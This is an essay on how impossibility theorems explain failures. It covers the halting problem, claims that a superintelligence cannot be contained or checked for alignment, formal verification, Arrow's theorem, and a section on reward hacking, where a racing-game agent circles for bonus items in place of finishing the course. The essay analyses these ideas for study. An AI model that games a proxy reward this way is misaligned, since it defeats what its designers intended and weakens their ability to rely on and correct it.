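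In *Explanation and Understanding*, Potochnik argues that the requirement has little support. Strevens adopted it to rule out either/or explanations, and he concedes that there may be other ways to do that. The requirement also conflicts with what scientists do. Biologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. They also explain things by fitness and camouflage, without concern for whether every instance is physically alike.

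Strevens handles such cases with what he calls a framework, the part of the story that an explanation takes for granted. If we ask why a man survived, given that somebody had poisoned him, the poison is background and the antidote makes the difference. Similarly, the equations can explain the size of a population, given that one species eats the other. Strevens accepts these explanations but ranks them below ones that go all the way down to physics. Potochnik would keep the frameworks but drop the ranking, because scientists seldom try to replace their framework explanations.

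The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Strevens some support. When very different things follow the same pattern, it is reasonable to want to know why, and an explanation that leaves this out seems incomplete. The reason need not be a physical similarity between them. For example, magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and physicists explain this by showing that most of their physical details are irrelevant to the behaviour.

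Hall would keep cohesion but change its basis, counting processes as similar if grouping them helps us organise our causal knowledge into informative generalizations. He hopes this would also solve the problem of the neurons, because the chain from C to E resembles many other chains of firing neurons.

The choice between these versions matters a great deal for impossibility theorems. A bored clerk, a broken scanner and a software bug can all make labels random, though they have little in common physically. By Strevens's strict standard, "some labels are random" is therefore a poor premise for a standalone explanation, and "the system is a computer program" is a worse one. That verdict seems wrong for the toy argument, because the proof shows why the source of the randomness is irrelevant. Potochnik's and Hall's versions both allow this kind of explanation.

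### How weakening can end in triviality

Strevens meant his account for causal explanations, and extending it to theorems raises a serious difficulty. If premises can be weakened without limit, every explanation reduces to a restatement of its outcome. Any premise that entails an outcome E is at least as strong as E, so the weakest such premise is E itself. If we keep some other premises B fixed, the weakest premise we can add to them to entail E is "if B, then E".

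The slide is gradual. P4 might weaken like this:

- A coin toss sets 10% of the labels.
- A coin toss sets some of the labels.
- Some of the pictures could carry either label.
- No rule that uses only the picture always gives the right label.

The third version looks like an improvement on the second because it also covers blurred pictures on which careful people disagree. The fourth restates the conclusion. Yet the third and fourth are logically equivalent if "some" means a share above zero. If some pictures could carry either label, no rule can always be right about them. If every picture could carry only one label, the rule that gives that label would always be right. So logical strength can't explain why the third is more informative than the fourth.

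A causal explanation has to follow the causes, which prevents this collapse because no event causes itself. A mathematical proof usually has no causal steps to follow, so something else has to stop the weakening. We could allow only deletions from a theorem's stated list of premises, but the result would then depend on how the author happened to divide them. If P1 and P4 were a single premise, we couldn't delete the chip without also deleting the noise. Requiring cohesion might also help, since random labels and black pictures make the conclusion true in very different ways, but it would bring its own problems.

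A more practical stopping point is the weakest premise that people can check without first knowing whether the failure occurs. The engineers can find out whether some pictures could carry either label by asking several people to label the same ones. Anyone who applies a theorem to a real system needs a check like this anyway, to support the claim that the theorem applies. The drawback is that the stopping point then depends on what people can measure, not on logic alone. The same question arises for Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination, where a weaker calibration premise might also be enough.

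### Steiner's characterizing property

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property" of the object it concerns, which distinguishes that object from others in its family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), varying this property should turn the proof into proofs of related theorems. Steiner's main example was the forwards-and-backwards proof for the sum 1 + 2 + … + n.

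Gijsbers compares this with a proof by induction. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is correct for n = 1. If it is correct for k, then the sum up to k + 1 is

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

so it is correct for k + 1 as well, and hence for every n. The proof is valid, but it starts with the formula already in hand, so it gives no help with the sum of the odd numbers. Removing premises would not repair it, because its fault isn't an unneeded premise.

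The toy argument does well by Steiner's standard. Suppose there are K kinds of picture, and a random draw from the K labels sets a share q of the labels. On those pictures any answer is wrong in (K − 1)/K of cases, so the lowest possible error is

q × (K − 1)/K.

With q = 10%, the error is 5% for two kinds and 9% for ten, and it falls to zero when q does. To explain why the error isn't zero, Strevens's procedure would reduce q to "more than zero" and K, the number of kinds, to "at least two". Steiner would keep both as quantities to vary, which is what an engineer needs when deciding whether to pay for better labels.

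Steiner's definition also has problems. Gijsbers objects that the first n numbers are not the only series with the symmetry that the proof uses, and that Steiner never says what a family is. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that whether a proof explains depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu offered as a counterexample Ernst Kummer's test for whether an infinite sum settles on a finite value. The test uses arbitrary sequences of positive numbers, and they argued that an arbitrary sequence has no characterizing property to vary. Gijsbers replies that being positive, at least from some point on, is such a property, since the test fails with the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on.

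*Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven 2002) revises Steiner's criterion. As Gijsbers describes the revision, an explanation needs two parallel proofs, one showing that objects of one kind have some property and the other showing that objects of a contrasting kind have an incompatible property. The label-noise argument meets this requirement, because the same calculation gives a positive minimum error when q is above zero and a minimum error of zero when q is zero. Turing's theorem fits it less well, because the proof that a checker can handle programs without loops or recursion has almost nothing in common with the construction of Contrary.

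## Explaining by showing that failure was unavoidable

For centuries inventors have designed machines that were supposed to run forever without fuel, using unbalanced wheels, magnets or floats in water. Conservation of energy seems to explain their failure better than a list of the faults in each design. An engineer can find those faults, but listing them makes the failures look like a run of bad luck, whereas conservation of energy means that no other arrangement of the parts would have worked either.

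Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. It shows that the outcome was more strongly necessary than ordinary causal laws could make it. If magnets had obeyed a different law of force, energy might still have been conserved, and 23 strawberries would certainly still not have divided evenly by three. Jansson and Saatsi connect the idea with what Salmon called the modal conception, on which explanations show "that what did happen had to happen".

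On this view, a theorem can explain a failure without showing what would have prevented it. Its main strength is its wide coverage, which mattered little on Woodward's account.

### Limits on what computers can do

Curtis-Trudel (2023), in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, applies Lange's account to what he calls limitative explanations, which explain why computers can't solve a problem, either at all or within a given amount of time or memory. He borrows a parable from a textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. An employee has to find a quick way of designing a component called a bandersnatch, and after weeks of work has found nothing much better than trying every possible design. The employee would like to be able to tell the boss: "I can't find an efficient algorithm because no such algorithm is possible!" Curtis-Trudel thinks the "because" is meant literally, as an explanation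 of why the employee can't find one.

His main example is the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will stop on a given input. The argument about the program Contrary fits into a few lines. Suppose a program H takes any program P and any input x, and always answers correctly whether P halts on x. Define a program C as follows:

C(P): if H(P, P) answers "halts", loop for ever; otherwise halt.

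Then C halts on its own text exactly when H(C, C) returns "does not halt". Since H is always right, C halts on its own text exactly when it doesn't, so H can't exist.

According to Curtis-Trudel, a laptop fails to solve this problem because it has a certain computational structure, and it is mathematically necessary that nothing with that structure can solve the problem. An ordinary causal explanation of what a computer does, such as why these words appear on a screen, follows the steps of a particular program. A limitative explanation is about what any sequence of such steps could achieve.

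Compilers provide a less familiar example. A compiler translates a program from one programming language into another, and often makes it shorter or faster in the process. A fully optimizing compiler would always produce the smallest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. To see why nobody can write one, take a program P and an input x, and write a new program that ignores its own input and runs P on x. If P never halts on x, the new program never halts on anything, and the smallest equivalent is a single line:

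L: goto L

If P does halt on x, the compiler has to produce something else, so anyone could solve the halting problem by looking at the compiler's output.

These proofs are about Turing machines, which read and write one symbol at a time on an endless tape, whereas a laptop works on 64 bits at once and keeps them in many separate places. Curtis-Trudel argues that the result still applies to laptops because two kinds of machine that can simulate each other can solve exactly the same problems. A solution for one can be turned into a solution for the other. An idealized laptop and a Turing machine can simulate each other, so if the laptop could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine could too. The same reasoning extends the limit to quantum computers and to people working with pencil and paper.

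Simulation preserves what a machine can compute, but not how quickly. For instance, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, but the best general methods take exponentially longer. A theorem about speed therefore carries over to fewer kinds of machine than a theorem about what is computable.

### From halting to harm

In the 1950s Henry Rice showed that the halting problem is one of many undecidable problems. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

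The proof uses the same trick as the compiler example. Suppose a program G has the property and programs that never halt lack it. (If they have it, we can argue about the opposite property instead.) To find out whether P halts on x, we write a program that first runs P on x and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when P halts on x.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is more than a hundred lines long, which are easy to check.

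Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this reasoning to dangerous AI. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program will harm people. Take a program T and an input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. The new program harms people exactly if T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The proof relies on these premises:

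- The checker has to handle every program and every input.
- The programs can use unlimited memory.
- The checker always finishes, and its answer is always correct.
- Some instruction harms people, while running T in isolation harms nobody.

Harm hardly matters to the argument. If we replace the harmful instruction with one that prints a soup recipe, the same proof shows that no checker can tell whether an arbitrary program will print the recipe. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. This generality is impressive, but it means the theorem can't explain why a superintelligent machine would be harder to check than a simple script.

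Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A cautious strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't meet this standard, though most people would call it containment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about confining powerful systems, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

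### Halting with limited memory

Curtis-Trudel raises a difficulty for his own account. Every real computer has a finite memory, and the halting problem is solvable for a machine with a known, finite memory. A machine with two bits of memory, for example, has only four possible configurations (00, 01, 10 and 11). If it is still running after four steps, it must have been in one of them twice. A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same configuration, so it will repeat itself for ever. For any finite memory, we can therefore find out whether the machine halts by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier configuration.

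So the theorem meant to explain the laptop's failure doesn't, strictly, apply to laptops. Curtis-Trudel replies that the idealization of unlimited memory is essential to the explanation. It leaves a computer's basic operations unchanged and shows what those operations could and couldn't achieve. On his view, running out of scratch paper reflects the world people happen to live in more than their ability to calculate. Assuming that a machine could carry out infinitely many steps in a second, by contrast, would change the operations themselves.

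This is a good defence of studying Turing machines, but it doesn't explain why a laptop fails at its actual task, which is solvable. It explains only why these operations wouldn't be enough even with unlimited memory.

A better reply appeals to the resources required. A deterministic machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ configurations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that ran through a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to try them all, and a laptop has billions of bits. The limit is then a practical one, and it doesn't depend on a false assumption about memory.

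Complexity theory makes this precise. One example is the problem of deciding, given a program, an input and a row of s marks, whether the program halts on that input without using more than s bits of memory. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can solve it using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³) with the length n of the question, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be quickly translated into it. So it can be solved in polynomial time only if every problem solvable in polynomial memory can be, and hardly any expert believes that they all can.

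If we instead write the limit in decimal, so that "300" takes three digits rather than 300 marks, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete. We can then show without any unproved assumption that every method needs more than polynomial memory, and therefore more than polynomial time. But this is partly because the input is now so short compared with the amount of memory it describes.

Both results describe how the resources needed to decide halting grow with a machine's memory, and only for the hardest programs. They don't set a minimum for machines with exactly 300 bits, let alone for a particular one. For example, if a 300-bit machine counts down from a million and stops, anyone who reads its program can see that it halts.

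Turing's argument also applies to programs with limited memory. Suppose a checker handles every program that needs at most 300 bits of working memory, not counting the space that holds the programs' text. If the checker needed only 250 bits, we could build Contrary around it within the 300, and the contradiction would return. So the checker needs more than 250 bits. A little over 600 is enough, with 300 to run a copy of the program and the rest to count its steps and detect when it has run too long not to have repeated itself.

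The contradiction requires the checker to be small enough that a program built from it is one of the programs it has to judge. Unlimited memory guarantees this for every checker, but the contradiction can arise without it.

### Programs that people have verified

Undecidability concerns all programs at once. For a single program and input, either the procedure that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "does not halt" is correct. We may not know which, but undecidability can't be the reason. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that programmers usually write programs so that it's easy to see that they halt. For instance, a program whose only loops run a fixed number of times must halt.

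Harder cases can also be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of their problem with "busy beavers", the Turing machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among machines with the same number of states. When they wrote their paper, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof, which confirmed that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer.

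In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about much more useful programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

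Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 existing fuzz tests would exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. A program that exits normally has halted, so the proofs establish that these programs halt on all those inputs, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

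No computer could try every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. But a proof can cover them all together, for example by showing that each pass through a loop leaves less of the input to read.

The guarantees hold only for a mathematical model of a single-threaded Linux program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor. As EconoTimes notes, they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library could return the wrong answer without crashing, or crash when another program uses it in a way the tests don't. Claude also had to repair some bugs before it could finish, and it failed to prove some of its targets. Those failures aren't evidence of undecidability, since a remaining bug or a lack of time would also produce them.

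Two more projects soon extended this work to other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering a complete Linux process on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and what the code should do. If those lines are wrong, the proofs remain valid but may not apply to the app on somebody's phone.

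Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of success. They say that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs". They also say it can't help with a superintelligence, partly because programmers would write one in a Turing-complete language, which can express any program a Turing machine could run. But programmers write ordinary libraries in Turing-complete languages too. Many programs in such a language may be easy to judge, even though some are impossible to judge.

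Their other reason is stronger. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, given suitable input. No checker can predict the outcome of such a program for every input, even though the program itself never changes. Similarly, a web browser runs whatever scripts a web page contains, and no checker can predict for every possible script whether it will stop. But limiting what a program can do doesn't require predicting what it would have done. The browser can stop a script after ten seconds, and it can deny every script access to the user's files.

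Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some given standard. But they add that one could build aligned systems from operations already proven to be aligned, and they want every system to have a guaranteed stopping point. Stopping is easy to guarantee for a language model, because it produces each word (or piece of a word) through a fixed number of arithmetic operations and the length of its answers can be limited, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether an answer is harmful.

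There may be a more ordinary reason why nobody can prove that a chatbot is harmless. "Does not harm anyone" has no exact definition for a conversation, whereas "does not crash" has one for a compiled program. Alfonseca and colleagues set this problem aside by supposing that people could state a perfect set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Their theorem therefore shows that another difficulty would remain even if people could define harm exactly. If engineers fail now because they lack that definition, the theorem doesn't explain their failure.

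Proofs about single programs have limits too. In any reliable system of proof rules, some programs never halt but have no proof that they don't. Otherwise we could run any program while searching through all the proofs, and eventually find out whether it halts. The best-known examples are programs built for the purpose, which search for a contradiction in the rules themselves. If this limit is to explain why a team couldn't verify a particular AI system, one would have to show that the system is such a case.

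### Whether the necessity does the explaining

For Jansson and Saatsi, as with the strawberries, the necessity matters only because the mathematics behind it also shows what the failure depends on. They allow that learning what a failure doesn't depend on can be useful too. Someone trying to cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once might think that success depends on where they start, and would learn something from hearing that it doesn't. They would learn nothing from hearing that stone bridges are no better than wooden ones, because they never thought they were. Jansson and Saatsi infer that such facts help by correcting mistakes and aren't a separate source of explanation.

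An example from Lipton supports them. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Amateurs have kept trying ever since. The task becomes possible if the ruler has two marks. Lipton advises that when methods of one kind are proved unable to solve a problem, we should look carefully at methods of other kinds. To follow this advice, we need to know what the impossibility depends on, not just that the task is impossible.

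Lange had considered this type of objection in 2013, before Jansson and Saatsi wrote. He answered that when we ask why everyone has failed to cross the bridges, we take their arrangement for granted. On his account, the mathematics explains the repeated failure by showing that nobody could have succeeded with the bridges arranged that way.

This answer is most convincing when many people have failed in different ways. The employee in the parable and the boss may both wonder whether a cleverer colleague would have found a fast method. A proof that there isn't one shows that no colleague could have, and neither of them needs to know how to change the bandersnatch problem to make it easier. The proof directly answers the question of why everyone failed, though Jansson and Saatsi could also call it the correction of a mistake.

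Lange's answer is weaker when only one system has failed. If a company asks why its engineers couldn't verify a particular product, the theorem about all programs doesn't settle whether anyone could have verified that product.

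## How to find the premises that carry a conclusion

Anyone who uses a theorem to explain a failure has to know which premises the theorem's conclusion needs. Reading the proof doesn't always settle this, because it may use a premise that another proof could do without, or rely on one that its author never wrote down.

### Dropping and weakening premises

The most direct test is to drop a premise and look for a counter-model, a case in which all the other premises hold and the conclusion fails. Take Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings of the candidates into one. Unanimity requires the result to put X above Y whenever every voter does. Independence requires the result's order of X and Y to depend only on how each voter orders those two. With three or more candidates, only a dictatorship, which always copies the same voter's ranking, satisfies both. Every premise has a counter-model:

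| Premise dropped | A rule that escapes the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Three or more candidates | Majority vote between two, with ties going to a fixed candidate |
| Unanimity | The same ranking whatever the votes |
| Independence | Points for each place in a voter's ranking, added up, with a fixed order for ties |
| Finitely many voters | Rules that exist only for infinite electorates |

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, which is easy to overlook because every real electorate is finite. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) recounts Peter Fishburn's finding that the other conditions no longer imply a dictator when there are infinitely many voters.

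A counter-model proves that the remaining premises aren't enough for the conclusion. A failed search for one doesn't prove that they are enough, since a counter-model may exist where nobody has looked. A counter-model can also be too absurd to be very informative. For example, dropping the unanimity premise allows an election whose result ignores the votes. Nobody wants such an election, so it is more useful to ask how much of the unanimity premise the theorem needs.

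Robert Wilson replaced the unanimity condition in Arrow's theorem with the much weaker condition that, for any two candidates X and Y, some combination of votes puts X above Y. Together with independence, this still implies a dictator or an "inverse dictator" whose ranking the result always reverses. So besides independence, the theorem needs little more than that votes can affect the order of every pair.

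*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) counts the rules that satisfy independence alone. With two voters and three candidates there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Only 94 satisfy independence: two copy a voter, two reverse one, six ignore the votes, and 84 let the voters decide only the order of two neighbouring candidates. Tang and Lin suggest that the impossibility comes mostly from independence, not from a conflict between independence and unanimity. Unanimity is much less strict, since 6¹⁸ rules satisfy it, about 100 trillion. But a less strict premise can still be necessary. Without unanimity, Arrow's conclusion fails, because 92 of the 94 rules satisfy independence without making either voter a dictator.

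### A worked example: reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy that is easier to define. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when such failures are possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

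A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) its total true reward, with later rewards counting for less. The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't count. Suppose a robot's owner cares equally about cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two reward functions are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't,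 no switch raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

A pair of reward functions can never be hackable if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies the same way, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues proved that every other pair is hackable if the policy set includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs exist.

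A small example shows why the set of policies matters. A robot has three policies: A does nothing, B sweeps once, and C sweeps twice and mops once. A policy's visit counts are the number of times it sweeps and the number of times it mops. The proxy reward gives one point per sweep, and the true reward gives one point per sweep plus half a point per mop.

| Policy | Sweeps, x | Mops, y | Proxy, x | True reward, x + 0.5y |
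|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 55% A, 45% C | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.125 |

The two reward functions agree on the ranking of A, B and C. If the robot can also toss a weighted coin at the start, it can follow A with a probability of 55% and C with a probability of 45%. B scores higher than this mixture on the proxy (1 to 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 to 1.125). The reward functions haven't changed, so the conclusion depends on the breadth of the policy set.

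The general proof works the same way. On the proxy, B is worth as much as a 50% chance of C (with A otherwise). On the true reward, B is worth only a 40% chance. A 45% chance of C therefore ranks below B on the proxy and above B on the true reward, as does any other chance between 40% and 50%. The two reward functions avoid every such reversal only if each policy is worth the same chance on both, and then they rank all policies alike.

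This version of the proof needs a robot that remembers its coin toss. A robot without memory would toss again at every step and wander up and down the hallway, so Skalse and colleagues had to prove the result separately for policies without memory.

They also tried weakening the premise. The theorem still holds if the robot uses only policies that are close to the best, or only ones that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. This is because the theorem needs just one policy for which any small change in the probabilities gives another policy in the allowed set.

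Having infinitely many policies isn't enough by itself. A different proxy, x − y, gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 1. It ties B with C, so it isn't equivalent to the true reward, but it never reverses the true reward's order. This remains so after adding every mixture of B and C, because they all score 1. Adding the mixture of A and C creates a reversal, because it scores only 0.45 on the proxy but still beats B on the true reward.

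The result about finite sets had a hidden premise. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. But if there are exactly two policies and the true reward favours one of them, any nontrivial proxy either agrees, which makes the two rewards equivalent, or disagrees, which makes them hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the result also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, and notes that the original proof used this condition without stating it. In the example, C's mop puts its visit counts off the line through A and B.

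A load-bearing premise, such as randomness or the plumber's double booking, need not make a difference to whether a real failure occurs. The boat could have circled or raced without any randomness, and its proxy would still have ranked the two in the wrong order.

A hackable proxy may also do no harm. In the example, C is best on both reward functions, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy does exactly what its owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They mention experiments by Alexander Pan and others, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A theorem that classes almost every proxy as hackable can't explain why hacking happened in those five settings and not in the other four.

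Much of the conclusion's strength comes from the definition, which counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, even though training is unlikely to find them. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Under its definition, the proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it gives less true reward than the base policy does.

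By that definition, nobody can hack the sweeping proxy in the example. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of this kind to prove, under its own assumptions, that its method produces unhackable proxies, so the change of definition replaces an impossibility result with a guarantee.

### Relaxing a premise by degrees

Some premises can be loosened gradually, which shows how the conclusion changes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a close relative of reward hacking. Some AI systems plan with a world model, which predicts how each action will change their surroundings. If the predictions are wrong, a plan may do well in the model and badly in reality. The paper proves a counterpart to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. If the policy set is broad enough, and the model and reality are neither equivalent nor trivial,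 some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. Taken alone, this result makes a slightly inaccurate model look no safer than a very inaccurate one.

The paper then disregards reversals below a chosen size. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so that a perfect run earns h in total. Let δ be the model's error, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situation for any action. When the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, the smaller of the two margins is at most

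h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

| Model error, δ | Largest margin when h = 10 | Largest margin when h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 |

The strict theorem therefore depends on counting every reversal, however small. If we ignore small reversals, the result depends on the model's accuracy and the length of the plan, and an engineer can change both. The paper's figures are worst cases from a specially built example, so a typical model may do much better.

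### Proving the same thing another way

A second proof from different premises can show that a premise isn't needed. Skalse and colleagues relied on both total rewards being weighted sums of the same visit counts. This premise doesn't hold with two world models, because the same policy has different visit counts in each.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead compares the directions in which the two scores rise fastest at each policy. If those directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one score and lowers the other, which gives a reversal. If they are the same everywhere, the two rankings are the same. This argument also covers reward hacking, so the theorem doesn't need both scores to depend on the same visit counts.

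However, the two proofs are less independent than they look. To show that policies with equal scores form a connected set, the new proof assumes that each policy's score is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so the conclusion may still depend on that assumption.

### Letting software search

Some theorems reduce to a case small enough for a computer to check. Tang and Lin proved by hand that if any rule met Arrow's conditions without a dictator in a larger election, another would do so with just two voters and three candidates. A program then confirmed in less than a second that no rule does so in the smaller case. The reduction mattered a great deal because attempts to have a theorem prover find proofs of Arrow's theorem automatically failed in all but minimal cases, according to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016).

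One of Tang and Lin's methods used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds. If the solver finds such an assignment after a researcher removes a premise, the assignment describes a counter-model. If none exists, other tools can shrink the list until removing any single condition would make the rest consistent.

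Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, demonstrate this with a theorem that, for three voters and three candidates, no rule can always elect a majority's first choice and also ensure that no voter ever gains by lying. Their encoding has 12,048 conditions, and nine of them are enough for a contradiction. None of the nine comes from the premise that the rule picks at most one winner.

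The premise that only one candidate can win seems unnecessary only because the encoding's condition against lying is so strict. When several candidates can win, the condition forbids a lie from producing any winner whom the liar prefers to the worst winner before the lie. With a milder condition, the theorem might well need the single-winner premise.

Solvers can also find exact thresholds. In 1988 Hervé Moulin studied voting rules that always elect a candidate who would beat every other one head to head. He proved that with four candidates and 25 voters, any such rule sometimes makes a voter better off staying at home. Brandt, Geist and Peters later used a solver to show that 12 voters are enough and that some rule avoids the problem with 11, so the exact minimum is 12.

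In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) searched a whole field this way: the study of how people should rank sets of objects when they will receive one object from a set but can't choose which. They checked about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, for up to eight objects. They found 84 minimal impossibilities, which are inconsistent combinations that become consistent if any axiom is removed. Economists had earlier published one of these combinations as consistent.

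The results show how much a premise's role depends on its companions. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more objects, no ranking of sets satisfies two plausible axioms:

- Dominance: adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything makes it worse.
- Independence: adding the same new object to two sets never reverses their order.

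According to the search, this theorem needs both halves of dominance and a complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of sets. Under an axiom of caution, getting a middling object for certain is better than getting either a better or a worse one without knowing which. If we add this axiom, five objects are enough, and the theorem no longer needs completeness or the second half of dominance.

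Proof checkers such as Lean offer a simpler test, since they can flag a hypothesis that a proof never uses. The theorem then holds without that hypothesis. A hypothesis that the proof does use may still be unnecessary, because a cleverer proof might avoid it.

### Premises that split, merge or hide

All these methods start from a list of premises, so which premise seems to carry the conclusion depends partly on how someone divides the assumptions into premises, as in the chip and random-label examples. John Bell proved that a certain kind of theory can't reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. One of his premises, factorisability, concerns measurements on two distant particles. In 1984 Jon Jarrett split it into two premises, that the result on one side doesn't depend on the setting of the distant instrument and that it doesn't depend on the distant result. Someone who had to reject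 factorisability can now reject just one half. When a theorem needs several premises jointly, as Arrow's does, there may be no good reason to single one out.

Missing premises cause more trouble. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives an example. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that the two can coexist but can't mix, and much of the work stopped. Within a few years, three groups did mix them, and so discovered supersymmetry. None was trying to evade the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it.

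Coleman and Mandula assumed that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which two operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. They did not list this assumption among their five conditions, so examining those conditions would not have revealed it. The new theories used graded Lie algebras, which also allow the sum AB + BA.

Dardashti separates the parts of such theorems so that assumptions like this are harder to miss. The same division works for reward hacking:

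| Part | Coleman and Mandula | Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mix the two kinds of symmetry | Find a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses it |
| Physical assumptions | For example, only finitely many kinds of particle below any given mass | Policies may choose actions at random |
| Mathematical structure | Lie algebras | Total reward as a weighted sum of visit counts |
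| Framework | A theory of how particles scatter | Environments with finitely many situations and actions |

### Theorems as maps and design rules

A contradiction among these parts doesn't show which of them to give up. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", because they mainly show the options for reaching a goal. If a theorem leaves open which part to reject, it also leaves open which part explains the failure. The physicists of the 1960s failed because ordinary Lie algebras were too restrictive, not because their goal was mathematically impossible.

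The words "at first" matter because Dardashti allows that an impossibility becomes more credible when the alternatives to a premise keep failing. The halting problem is undecidable on every standard definition of a general-purpose computer, so few people now expect to escape Turing's theorem by changing the mathematical structure, and the remaining option is to change the goal.

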